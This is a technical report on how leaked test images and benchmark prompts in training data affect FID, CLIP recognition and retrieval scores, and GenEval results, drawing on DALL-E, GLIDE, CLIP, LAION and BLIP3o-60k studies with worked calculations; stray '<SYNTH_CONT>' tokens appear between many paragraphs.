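Ramesh and colleagues used a model trained to detect copies to find the COCO photographs in DALL-E's training data. For each validation photograph, they found the closest training image, then sorted the pairs by similarity, inspected them and chose a threshold by hand. They wanted to miss as few copies as possible, so the matches probably include some look-alikes. They found matches for 12% of the images in CUB, the bird collection, and about 21% of COCO's validation photographs, whose captions were not in the training data.

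The DALL-E researchers calculated FID twice for the same generated pictures, first against the full reference set and then against a reference set without the photographs that matched training images. They repeated the comparison after blurring the real and generated pictures by various amounts, because DALL-E compresses images heavily and loses fine detail. They found no significant difference on either COCO or CUB, but the paper shows these results as curves without stating the size of the differences.

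*GLIDE* repeated the check by removing every photograph similar to a training image, which shrank the reference set by 21% and raised FID from 12.24 to 12.89. The paper suggests that the smaller reference set could explain most of this increase.

FID tends to be higher when researchers calculate it from fewer pictures. The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and estimating them from tens of thousands of pictures leaves random errors that add to the distance. This bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pictures. If it accounted for the whole increase of 0.65, the limited size of the original reference set would already have added about 2.4 points to the score of 12.24. Repeatedly removing a random 21% of the photographs from the full set instead would show how much the smaller size alone raises the score.

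The way the photographs were selected could also have raised the FID, even if the model had never copied a photograph. The search removed those that most resembled the training data, so the remaining ones were probably less typical of what the model had learned to generate.

Later readers have not always accounted for the overlap. The survey book *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reproduces both GLIDE scores but finds the result more impressive because the model was not trained on COCO.

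### What the checks could not detect

Both checks changed the reference set but kept the same generated pictures, so any improvement in those pictures from training on leaked photographs was the same in both calculations.

Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both the real photographs and the generated pictures, but a mean of 0 in the real photographs and 1 in the generated pictures. The one-feature formula gives a distance of (0 − 1)² + (1 − 1)² = 1. If 21% of the generated pictures are instead faithful copies of leaked photographs, and the leaked photographs are typical of the whole set, the distance falls to about 0.63, as the next calculation shows.

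Removing the leaked photographs from the reference set doesn't undo this improvement. The remaining photographs still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance is still 0.63. A check like DALL-E's would show no change, even though copying had improved the score by more than a third.

The checks can detect whether the leaked photographs are an unusual group that raises or lowers the score. DALL-E's result suggests that they weren't such a group, but it doesn't show what the score would have been without the leak.

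Researchers could run a more sensitive check, without training another model, by calculating FID separately for leaked and unleaked photographs. In a test with 30,000 captions and 21% overlap, about 6,300 captions belong to leaked photographs. Researchers would compare the pictures generated from those captions with the leaked photographs alone, then do the same for 6,300 other captions and their photographs. Both scores would have a similar upward bias because the groups are the same size. If the model had copied many leaked photographs, the leaked group's score should be clearly lower. That group might also be easier to draw, so researchers would need to run the same comparison on a generator that hadn't trained on those photographs.

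### How much copying lowers FID

In the one-feature example, let *c* be the share of generated pictures that are copies of real photographs. The mean of the generated set is then 1 − *c*, and its variance is 1 + *c*(1 − *c*), because it mixes two groups with different means. The distance becomes

(1 − *c*)² + (√(1 + *c*(1 − *c*)) − 1)²

With *c* = 0.21, the first part is 0.624 and the second is 0.006, for a total of 0.63. This is the extreme case in which the model reproduces every leaked photograph when given its caption.

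If a generator reproduces only one leaked photograph in a hundred, copies make up 0.21% of its output, or 63 of 30,000 pictures, and the distance falls from 1 to about 0.996. The improvement is almost 90 times larger if it reproduces all of them, although the overlap between the training data and the test is 21% in both cases.

Copying can lower the distance somewhat more when the main fault of the generated pictures is a lack of variety. Suppose both sets have a mean of 0, but the generated pictures have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. The distance is 0.25 without copying. It falls by 48%, to 0.13, if 21% of the generated pictures are copies, and by only 0.6% if 0.21% are copies.

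Judging from these examples, a generator that would have an FID of 12 without copying would improve its score by about 4 to 6 points if it reproduced every leaked photograph, and by 0.05 to 0.08 if it reproduced one in a hundred. These are rough estimates of scale rather than predictions, because a real FID combines 2,048 features and copying could matter more for features that hardly vary in the model's own pictures.

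Copying is an unlikely explanation for the large gaps between early models. Imagen scored 7.27 and DALL-E 2 scored 10.39. If the two models were otherwise equally good, copies would have to make up roughly 12% to 16% of Imagen's output, or 3,600 to 4,800 pictures, to produce that gap. Copying on that scale would be hard to miss. However, about a hundred copies could produce a gap of a tenth of a point.

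### What determines the reproduction rate

The most important factor is probably how often a photograph appears in the training data. Each appearance gives the model another chance to learn the picture in detail. When Stable Diffusion 3's developers removed near-duplicates from their training data, the number of probably memorised pictures fell by about 80%.

Overlap rates usually count a test photograph once, however many copies the corpus contains, so a model trained on a corpus with a lower overlap rate can still reproduce more test photographs. Suppose one corpus contains one copy each of 21% of the test photographs, and a model trained on it reproduces one in a thousand of those. Copies then make up 0.02% of its output. Now suppose another corpus contains only 1% of the test photographs, but hundreds of copies of each, and a model trained on it reproduces 30% of those. Copies then make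 up 0.3% of its output, about 14 times as much.

The size of the training set also matters, because a model with more capacity relative to its data can store more of that data. *Ambient Dataloops* (Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which diffusion models memorised small training sets. DALL-E had 12 billion parameters and 250 million training pairs, and Ramesh and colleagues found no signs of overfitting when they tested it on about 606,000 held-out images. This suggests that the model hadn't memorised its training data on a large scale, although an average over so many images could hide a few thousand memorised ones. DALL-E's compression also prevented it from reproducing fine detail.

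Copying also depends on the prompt, and is most likely when the prompt matches the photograph's training caption. In image-only contamination, the COCO caption used as the prompt differs from the training caption. *GLIDE* describes a test under conditions that favour copying, in which the developers gave a small version of the model 30,000 prompts from its own training data. They used CLIP to measure how close each result was to the original picture, then inspected the closest pairs and found no faithful copies. If the inspection would have caught any copy, the true rate was probably below 3 in 30,000, or 0.01%, and copying at that rate would have almost no effect on FID. But this version had 300 million parameters, compared with 3.5 billion in the main model, and larger models may memorise more.

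Generating many candidates and keeping the best could raise the share of copies. If a model reproduces a certain photograph once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one copy among 512 candidates is about 40%. The copy would still have to rank first, but a real photograph that fits its caption well has a good chance of doing so. DALL-E's results on COCO used this procedure, so the share of copies among the scored images could be higher than the reproduction rate for a single attempt.

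### Resemblance to COCO

Training data can also lower FID by making all of a model's pictures slightly more like COCO photographs. In the one-feature example, moving the mean of the generated pictures from 1 to 0.9 lowers the distance to 0.81. Replacing 10% of the generated pictures with copies of test pictures lowers it by almost the same amount, so FID alone cannot show whether a model copies test pictures or makes pictures that resemble them.

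Hsu and colleagues think that their long training captions and stylised pictures worsened their COCO scores, which were 19.34 and 18.74 for two model sizes. They did not test this by training on different data, but other experiments show that resemblance between training and evaluation data can have a large effect on scores.

The clearest example is in *CogView2*. Fine-tuning CogLM, the model at the core of that generator, on COCO reduced its FID from 24.0 to 19.2 after 2,500 steps and to 17.5 after 7,500. If the fine-tuning data excluded the validation photographs, the entire 6.5-point improvement came from learning what COCO pictures and captions are like. This condition matters because COCO's 2017 training set contains most of its 2014 validation set. The team also noted that much of their original training data showed single objects, whereas COCO shows objects in everyday scenes.

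New captions can improve a generator's FID a good deal, even when no test photographs are added to its training data. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) describes two fine-tuning runs on the same images, one with the original alt text and one with new machine-written captions. The new captions improved COCO FID significantly, while the same number of steps with the alt text brought only a minor improvement. Better captions probably help with many kinds of prompt, so the gain isn't purely an effect of resemblance to COCO.

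Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues describe a similar change in how existing pictures are used. Their baseline model trained on four datasets, including one of generated images with visible faults, and had a COCO FID of 12.37. An earlier method, which used the faulty images only at high noise levels, where their flaws matter less, lowered the FID to 10.61. Partly repairing the images with that model and training again lowered it to 10.06. The GenEval score rose from 0.44 to 0.47 with the earlier method and stayed at 0.47 after training on the repaired images.

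Copied test images and a general resemblance between the training data and the test set can affect a score at the same time. DALL-E's training data included part of YFCC100M and Conceptual Captions, which Ramesh and colleagues describe as an extension of COCO. This data's resemblance to COCO might have helped DALL-E's score more than the copies did, but the published checks don't separate the two effects.

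### Noise from seeds and settings

Even without contamination, FID varies when researchers repeat an evaluation. Each generated picture starts from random noise, so a new random seed produces a different set of pictures. Hsu and colleagues evaluated each of their ImageNet models with five seeds and 50,000 pictures per seed, and the standard deviation of FID was at most 0.03.

The variation was larger in *Shiva-DiT* (2026), a paper on making diffusion generators more efficient. With the prompts fixed and five seeds per version, the standard deviation of the FID ranged from 0.07 to 0.27. Using the same prompts and seeds for both models in a comparison removes only part of this noise. The FID difference between one efficient version and the original model ranged from −0.74 to −1.36 across the five seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. At that level of noise, reliably detecting a difference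 of 0.05 would take well over 100 seeds.

Retraining adds another source of variation, because the seed also determines the order of the training data and the noise added to it. *NoiseRater* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.13 on ImageNet across runs with different seeds. All the runs continued from the same partly trained model, so these figures probably understate the variation between models trained from scratch. *The FID Lottery* (2026) separates the variation due to training from the variation due to generating pictures. The variation due to training depended on which sources of randomness the researchers varied, while the variation due to generating pictures stayed about the same. The paper notes that studies of variation between trained models are still rare for image generators.

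Technical choices can affect the Fréchet Inception Distance as much as random seeds do. When Hsu and colleagues changed the numerical solver that turns noise into a picture, the ranking of two of their models reversed. The first model's score fell from 2.15 to 2.09, and the second's rose from 2.08 to 2.12.

The table compares these effects with the estimates for copying. The figures come from different models and datasets, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

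| What changes | Effect on FID | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation seed, on ImageNet | Standard deviation up to 0.03 | Hsu and colleagues |
| The evaluation seed, with fixed prompts | Standard deviation 0.07–0.27 | *Shiva-DiT* |
| The seed for the last part of training | Standard deviation 0.02–0.13 | *NoiseRater* |
| 1% of leaked photographs reproduced, at 21% overlap | 0.05–0.08 lower | Calculation for an FID of 12 |
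| All leaked photographs reproduced, at 21% overlap | 4–6 lower | Calculation for an FID of 12 |
| Matched photographs removed from the reference set | 0.65 higher | *GLIDE* |
| Different use of one faulty dataset | 2.3 lower | Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on COCO | 6.5 lower | *CogView2* |

When a model reproduces few of the leaked images, copying improves its FID by about as much as the score varies between seeds. To improve an FID of 12 by half a point, roughly twice the largest standard deviation in the table, a model would have to copy about 1.5% to 2% of its output from the test set. With 21% overlap, it would have to reproduce 7% to 10% of the leaked photographs. This is possible with a small or heavily repeated training set, but seems unlikely for photographs that appear once in a web corpus.

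Copying always lowers the FID, whereas seed noise can raise or lower it. Averaging many evaluations reduces the noise but not the effect of copying, so a very precise FID can still be too low.

### Disagreement with human ratings

A lower FID doesn't always mean better pictures, even when no test photographs have leaked. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reports human ratings of pictures that four models made from 1,000 COCO captions. Three people rated each picture from 1 to 5 for fidelity (how much it looked like a real photograph) and for how well it matched the caption.

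| Model | FID (lower is better) | Human fidelity rating (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 29.57 | 2.19 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 32.19 | 3.09 |
| LAFITE | 34.46 | 1.77 |
| GLIDE, small public version | 39.80 | 2.56 |

FID ranked CogView2 first, while people ranked it third and preferred Stable Diffusion. GLIDE had the worst FID but the second-best fidelity rating. FID and the human ratings put three of the six pairs of models in the same order, which is no better than chance, although four models are too few to establish a general rate of agreement.

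GLIDE's poor score may be partly due to a mismatch between its training data and COCO. Its developers had removed pictures of people from the training data of the version they released, and many COCO photographs show people. A model that can't draw a common subject will produce a set of images with different statistics, even if the rest of its pictures look fairly realistic. In this case a high FID correctly reflects a missing ability but is a misleading measure of how realistic the individual pictures look.

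Developers can also choose settings that favour FID over human preference. Guidance, for example, makes a generator follow its prompt more closely but usually reduces the variety of its images. *GLIDE* reports FID at a guidance scale of 1.5 because that gave the best score, but its developers chose 3.0 for human comparisons after testing which scale people preferred.

FID placed CogView2 about 10 points ahead of GLIDE, although people rated GLIDE's pictures as more realistic. Correcting for copied photographs would change FID by only a few hundredths of a point. That would make it slightly more accurate as a comparison with COCO, but it wouldn't correct the ranking.

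### The missing experiment

Measuring the effect of leaked photographs on FID directly would require training two generators that differ only in whether their training data includes those photographs. No such experiment on a text-to-image generator seems to have been published, so estimates of the effect still rely on overlap rates, signs of memorisation and calculations like those above.

*Controlling Style and Semantics in Weakly-Supervised Image Generation* (2019) describes a generator trained on Visual Genome, where about half the images also appear in COCO. Before training, the researchers removed every image that overlapped with their COCO validation set. This protects the test, but measuring the effect of the overlap would also require a model trained with those images left in.

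The experiment need not be expensive. The baseline model that Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues used comes from a project that trained a generator from scratch in two days on eight GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, one run would cost about $770. Researchers could train two versions of the model and add a few thousand COCO validation photographs to the training data of only one, varying the number of copies across groups of photographs. Using new captions in one set of runs and COCO's own in another would separate the effects of image-only and full contamination.

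Three runs of each version would cost about $4,600 for one type of caption. If retraining adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.13, the highest figure in *NoiseRater*, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.11, and the experiment could detect an effect of about 0.3 points. It would miss the smallest effects in the calculations, but scoring each group of inserted photographs separately could show how many copies of a photograph it takes before the model starts to reproduce it. Larger generators would need their own tests, since they can memorise more but usually train on far more pictures.

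## What leaked images do to recognition and retrieval scores

Recognition and retrieval tests measure image-text encoders such as CLIP, which many image generators contain. Stable Diffusion, for example, uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. Researchers also score generated pictures by their CLIP similarity to the prompt. If leaked test images inflate an encoder's scores, developers may choose the wrong encoder for processing prompts or scoring pictures.

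The effect of leaks is easier to study in recognition and retrieval than in image generation. FID gives one number for a whole set of pictures, whereas a recognition test marks each image right or wrong, so researchers can compare leaked images directly with the rest. In a zero-shot recognition test, CLIP compares an image with a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the closest text is taken as the answer. In a retrieval test, CLIP is used to find an image's caption among thousands of others.

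### OpenAI's check of CLIP

OpenAI checked CLIP for contamination when it released the model in 2021. It ran a duplicate detector on 35 test sets rather than removing all test images before training, which would have required knowing every future test. For each set, it chose a threshold by inspecting the matches, then divided the images into overlapping and clean. It estimated how much the overlap raised the score by subtracting the accuracy on the clean images from the accuracy on the full set.

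The median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%, and nine sets had none. Accuracy changed by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven sets, and only two of those changes were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The largest increase was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a bird recognition test where 12.1% of the images overlapped. This implies that CLIP was about five points more accurate on the overlapping images than on the clean ones (0.6 / 0.121).

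Country211, which tests whether a model can identify the country where a photograph was taken, had the highest overlap with CLIP's training data, 21.5%, because both include photographs from YFCC100M. Yet the overlap raised CLIP's score by only 0.2 points. The training captions of the copied photographs often didn't mention the location, so the contamination was mostly image-only, and CLIP learned little about the answers from the images alone.

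OpenAI's researchers name two weaknesses in this method. They couldn't check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million training images. Missed copies stay in the clean group and raise its score, so if the detector finds half of the copies, the measured inflation is only about half of the real inflation. The overlapping images may also be easier or harder than the others for reasons unrelated to training. In Kinetics-700, a set of video clips, many of the matches were black frames between scenes, and accuracy on the overlapping group was about 20 points lower.

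*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the analysis on this second point. Since CLIP's training data isn't public, the study used YFCC100M as a partial substitute and removed images similar to those in it from several tests. CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2, a newer set of ordinary photographs, but rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have altered textures. The study attributes the fall to lost overlap, but the removed photographs may also have been easier, so this comparison has the same weakness as OpenAI's.

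### A large gap and a small change

Ramos and colleagues made a similar comparison with an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M. They tested it on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and added random groups of the same size as the leaked groups.

| Validation images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.18% |
| Exact copies | 271 | 60.15% |
| Random group | 271 | 53.51% |
| Near-duplicates | 2,281 | 67.65% |
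| Random group | 2,281 | 54.84% |
| All except the near-duplicate group | 47,719 | 53.54% |

The model was 14 points more accurate on the near-duplicate group than on the remaining images, but removing that group lowered the overall score by only 0.64 points. Both figures are correct because the group is less than 5% of the test:

(2,281 × 67.65 + 47,719 × 53.54) / 50,000 = 54.18

The paper also gives 2,281 as the number of remaining images, but that must be an error, because two groups of equal size would give an overall accuracy of 60.6%.

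A difference of 0.64 points can still change a ranking if two models have close scores and only one has trained on the copies. The effect grows in proportion to the overlap, so with the same 14-point gap and an overlap of 10%, the overall score would be 1.4 points higher than the score on the clean images.

### Retrieval

Ramos and colleagues also tested the OpenCLIP model on Flickr30k. They drew 200 photographs from each group, had the model search for the right caption among 31,783, and repeated this ten times. The model ranked the right caption first for 45.6% of photographs with an exact copy in LAION, 36.0% of those without one, and 34.3% of a random group. It ranked the right caption in the top ten for 79.2% of photographs with an exact copy and 66.2% of those without one.

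Near-duplicates made much less difference. The model ranked the right caption first for 34.9% of them and 33.1% of the others, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated draws. But in the ImageNet test, near-duplicates had a larger advantage than exact copies. This may be because a model has to find the caption of one particular photograph in a retrieval test, while a similar picture of a goldfish is enough to help it recognise goldfish.

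Results for the exact copies also varied less between draws, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points against about 3 for the other photographs. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training on the leaked photographs made the model's results more stable. A simpler explanation is that their overlap rates imply only about 230 exact copies, so each draw of 200 contained almost the same photographs. Drawing 200 photographs from 230 gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points by chance alone.

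Exact copies make up about 0.7% of Flickr30k, and scores on them are about 12 points higher than on the full set. Even if copying caused the whole difference, it raised the overall score by only about 0.1 points.

### Copies with conflicting labels

Leaks can also lower a score when the leaked labels conflict with the test labels. ImageNet's training set contains exact copies of 789 validation images, and a ResNet-50 classifier trained on it got only 30.2% of them right, compared with 81.2% of the other validation images. It did worse on the copied images because 778 of them have a different label in the training set. The classifier was right on all 11 images with matching labels and on 29% of those with conflicting labels.

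Removing the exact copies from the test raised ResNet-50's overall accuracy by 0.8 points, a larger change than any increase OpenAI attributed to overlap.

Near-duplicates had a similar effect. ResNet-50 was right on 96% of those with matching labels and 31% of those with conflicting labels. This suggests that it had memorised training labels, though some of the photographs were probably hard anyway. A picture of a keyboard and a monitor, for instance, could reasonably have either label. But a classifier that had never seen such pictures and chose between two equally plausible labels would be right about half the time, which is clearly more than 31%.

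Copies within one dataset affect other benchmarks too. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two collections of very small labelled pictures, have near-duplicates in the same collection's training set.

### Are leaked images easier?

The 14-point gap on ImageNet may overstate how much copying raised accuracy. People are more likely to repost clear pictures of popular subjects, which a model will probably recognise more easily whether or not it trained on them. A similarity search also finds more matches for subjects that appear often on the web. The random groups control for the number of images but not for their difficulty.

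A control model not trained on the copies would help separate these explanations, but Ramos and colleagues report none for their zero-shot test. Sun and colleagues had such a control in their JFT-300M check, and the model trained on the copies gained no visible advantage from them.

The results on exact copies also cast doubt on whether training on copies caused the gap. If it did, exact copies should help at least as much as near-duplicates, but the model's accuracy was 7.5 points lower on exact copies than on near-duplicates. With only 271 exact copies, the margin of error is about six points, so the true difference may be smaller. Still, the pattern fits better with some of the advantage coming from popular subjects that have many similar pictures.

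### Retraining without similar images

A stronger test is to remove the images from the training data and train the model again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using CLIP and LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without most of its duplicates. They first found that CLIP's accuracy correlated with how similar the test images were to its training images. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test of drawings, CLIP recognised 35% of the drawings with no similar picture in LAION and up to 69% of those with a copy.

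For the retraining experiment, they added ImageNet's training photographs to LAION-200M. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that photograph was. They then trained a new CLIP model for each of six tests.

| Test | LAION images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
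| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.66% | 68.62% |
| ImageNetV2 | 274,325 | 59.70% | 59.84% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 138,852 | 23.33% | 22.99% |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and positions) | 266,025 | 43.99% | 43.73% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other artwork) | 5,735,749 | 72.90% | 69.48% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.21% | 44.78% |

The first row is the closest available check on the result of Ramos and colleagues. If copying had caused their entire gap, removing the copies from the training data should have lowered accuracy by roughly 0.6 points, but it fell by 0.04. Scores on this test varied by a few tenths of a point among the retrained models, so noise could hide an effect of 0.1 points but probably not one of 0.6. The comparison is imperfect because adding ImageNet's training set made the model much better at this test and left some copies in place. However,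 Mayilvahanan and colleagues found similar trends without that set.

The drop of 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch is too large for copies alone to explain. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches. Even if accuracy on those sketches fell from 69% to zero after retraining, the overall score would fall by only about two points. Unless the search missed many copies, most of the loss came from removing pictures that resembled the test images but weren't copies.

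The retrained model still recognised 44.78% of the sketches. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to recognise about 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the scale and variety of CLIP's training data matter more to its success than close similarity to the test images.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) challenged that conclusion in a follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They found that the earlier training set still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other artworks, even after the close matches to all six tests had been removed. A model could have learned what a drawn dog looks like from this artwork, without training on any picture close to the test.

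Researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained a classifier on most of them, and used it to select 57 million images that were almost all ordinary photographs. They then trained one CLIP model on these images and another on 57 million random images from the same corpus. The model trained on photographs had 17.8% accuracy on artwork, compared with 39.6% for the model trained on random images. On photographs, it did slightly better, with 39.7% against 37.0%. Replacing 13 million of the training photographs with artwork raised accuracy on artwork to 40.8%.

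The study calls the presence of a test's style in the training data "domain contamination", which is resemblance in this report's terms. CLIP's usual score on artwork is therefore fair evidence that it can recognise drawings, but poor evidence that it could handle a style it had never seen.

However, training on other styles can help a model with an unfamiliar one. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes CLIP models trained on different mixtures of styles and tested on a style that some of the mixtures left out. Models trained on a wide range of styles generalised better than those trained almost entirely on photographs.

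Pictures of the right subject can improve a score even more than pictures in the right style. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* searched LAION-2B for captions naming the aircraft types in a recognition test, and kept 139,000 images after removing poor matches and detected copies of test images. Fine-tuning CLIP on these images raised its accuracy from 64.9% to 82.7%, measured with a simple classifier trained on CLIP's output. CLIP had already trained on LAION-2B, so most of the gain probably came from concentrating on aircraft and using the aircraft types as labels. This gain of almost 18 points, made without known copies of test images, is much larger than any overall change found in the leakage studies.

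### How often a concept appears

One way to measure resemblance is to count how often the things in the test appear in the training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects such as "goldfish" or "hat", from 27 test sets. They searched the captions with a text index and the images with an automatic tagger, and counted a training pair only if a concept appeared in both. They then compared the counts with the scores of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

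The scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

score ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(number of training pairs)

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of points, *b*. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of mopeds raised accuracy by five points, the next five points would take a total of 100,000 pictures. For the generators, the main measure was an automatic score of how attractive the pictures looked. Human ratings and CLIP similarity to the prompt followed similar trends.

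Common concepts also tend to have more close matches to test images, which could produce the same trend. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from LAION-200M and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell substantially but was still higher for more frequent concepts. They also found the trend in a model trained only on generated images and captions. These checks make copying an unlikely explanation, though frequent concepts may also be easier to recognise for other reasons, such as having a more distinctive shape.

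They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, and Stable Diffusion models often drew the wrong thing when asked for these concepts. A generator can therefore do well on COCO prompts, which mostly name common objects, and badly on rarer subjects, even if its training data contains no COCO photographs.

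### Adding copies on purpose

The most direct way to measure contamination is to add a known amount of it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues did this with language models in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (January 2026). They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, to ordinary web text. They trained a separate model for each combination of number of copies and model size, from 34 million to 344 million parameters.

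With up to ten copies, the models solved almost none of the problems, much like models with no contamination. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, because the models had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

A single copy of the test measurably lowered the models' prediction error, though it didn't help them answer. The researchers fitted a curve to the error of the uncontaminated models to estimate how low it could go with unlimited computing power. Almost every model trained with one copy of the test was below that limit. An image generator might likewise get slightly better at reconstructing a leaked photograph from noise without ever producing a recognisable copy, and the leak would then barely change its FID.

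Further training could hide the contamination. When the researchers trained for up to 16 times as long on new text, error on the test fell for clean models but rose for heavily contaminated ones. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems reduced error for models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and increased it for those trained on more. The scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40 when the software chose words more randomly instead of always taking the most likely one. Image generators start from random noise, so to copy a test photograph reliably, a model would have to reach the same picture from many different starting points.

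The threshold of about 100 copies doesn't carry over directly to images. One hundred copies of MATH make up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest's, but 100 copies of each of the 30,000 photographs in a COCO test would equal only about 0.13% of the 2.32 billion English pairs in LAION-5B. Schaeffer and colleagues also caution that their models are small and that they used only one test.

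Contamination at the level found on the web may have little effect on language models too. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that a model with seven billion parameters scored no lower on two popular tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, when detected questions and answers from those tests were removed from its web training data. The search may have missed reworded copies, but the copies it detected probably hadn't inflated the scores.

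The experiment proposed earlier for FID would train one model on a different number of copies of each photograph. Schaeffer and colleagues consider that design cheaper but messier for language models. In an image generator, photographs copied many times could affect how the model draws the others. Training separate small models with 0, 1, 10 and 100 copies would avoid this, and three runs at each level would cost about $9,200.

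Researchers could adapt the rewritten problems to images by prompting each model with the original COCO caption, a paraphrase, and a version with one detail changed. For the moped photograph, they might ask for a blue helmet instead of a red one. If the model still drew the same rider, bridge and clouds with a red helmet, it would be reproducing the photograph instead of following the prompt.

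## When benchmark prompts and templates enter training data

Only the text of a prompt benchmark can leak into training data, and that text is usually public and easy to imitate. The clearest measured case involves GenEval, whose prompts all follow a few fixed patterns.

### GenEval's six templates

Ghosh and colleagues wrote six sentence templates and filled them with randomly chosen words. The objects come from COCO's 80 categories and the colours from a list of 11 basic terms. Counts run from two to four, and one object can be above, below, left or right of another. The table gives an example of each template. Its last column gives the number of possible word combinations, which is an upper limit because some make little sense.

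| Task | Prompts in the test | Example of the format | Possible prompts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | a photo of a bench | 80 |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a bench and a dog | 6,320 |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of three dogs | 240 |
| Colour | 94 | a photo of a red car | 880 |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog below a bench | 25,280 |
| Two coloured objects | 100 | a photo of a red car and a blue bench | 695,200 |

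The one-object, counting and colour tasks, which make up half of the overall score, have only 1,200 possible prompts in total. A developer who included all of them in the training data would cover every test item for those tasks, even without having seen the test.

GenEval runs Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO, on each picture and checks whether it finds the requested objects. To check position, it compares the centres of the detector's bounding boxes. To check colour, it cuts out each object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to choose the best-fitting colour. A picture passes only if every requested element is right, and the overall score is the average of the six pass rates. In 2023, these automatic results agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time.

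Any picture that fits a benchmark prompt is a correct answer. Training data can therefore reveal an answer by pairing the prompt, or a very similar one, with any picture that fits it. Another image generator can make such a picture in seconds.

### The pairs in BLIP3o-60k

BLIP3o-60k is a public training set of images made by GPT-4o's image generator, each paired with its prompt. Developers use it for distillation, or training one model on the output of a stronger one. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (Xie, Darrell and colleagues, September 2025) reported that about 7,000 of the dataset's image-prompt pairs, roughly 12%, nearly duplicate GenEval's templates. That is a far larger share than any test photograph makes up of a web crawl.

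They measured the effect on Harmon-1.5B, a small model that both interprets and generates images. They fine-tuned one copy on all of BLIP3o-60k and another on the set without the 7,000 pairs. They also trained copies on the same pictures without captions, using the method that is the paper's main subject. The model receives its own numerical encoding of a picture, along with a stock instruction such as "Describe the image in detail", and learns to redraw the picture.

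| Training | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.9 | 80.93 |
| With captions, all of BLIP3o-60k | 84.95 | 85.19 |
| With captions, template pairs removed | 80.88 | 85.24 |
| Without captions, all of BLIP3o-60k | 85.21 | 86.50 |
| Without captions, template pairs removed | 84.76 | 86.37 |
| With captions, Midjourney pictures instead | 74.76 | 80.89 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the full set raised the GenEval score by 12.05 points. Removing the template pairs reduced that gain by 4.07 points, or about 34%, which is equivalent to roughly 23 of the 553 prompts. The DPG-Bench score, which comes from long, detailed prompts, barely changed. Xie and colleagues conclude that the pairs improve GenEval scores without improving general ability, and they left BLIP3o-60k out of their main experiments.

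The size of the effect is too uncertain to justify two decimal places, because the fine-tuned models have only one random seed each, while the base score is an average over 12. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), Chen and Pan trained each version of another generator five times. Judging from their standard errors, GenEval scores typically varied by 1.4 to 3.5 points between runs. Chen and Pan used reinforcement learning, whose results may vary more than those of ordinary fine-tuning. Still, repeating Xie and colleagues' comparison could give an effect of two points or of six.

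The set remains in use, for example in the training data of NVIDIA's 2026 image generator, described earlier.

### Leaked test or useful practice?

The 7,000 pairs also train the model on counting, colours and positions, so a lower score after removing them could reflect the loss of that training or of any familiarity with the test.

The training without captions used the same pictures, and removing the template pairs lowered the score by only 0.45 points, so the pictures themselves contributed little. The benefit in ordinary fine-tuning must have come mainly from connecting the prompts to the pictures. But a model also needs that connection to learn what "three" or "to the left of" means, so this result fits both explanations.

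DPG-Bench is a weaker control than it seems. Its questions cover objects, attributes and relations, so better general skills should raise its score too. However, BLIP3o-60k also contains long prompts like those in DPG-Bench, and these stayed in the training data. Training on them may already have provided most of the practice that helps a model score well on DPG-Bench.

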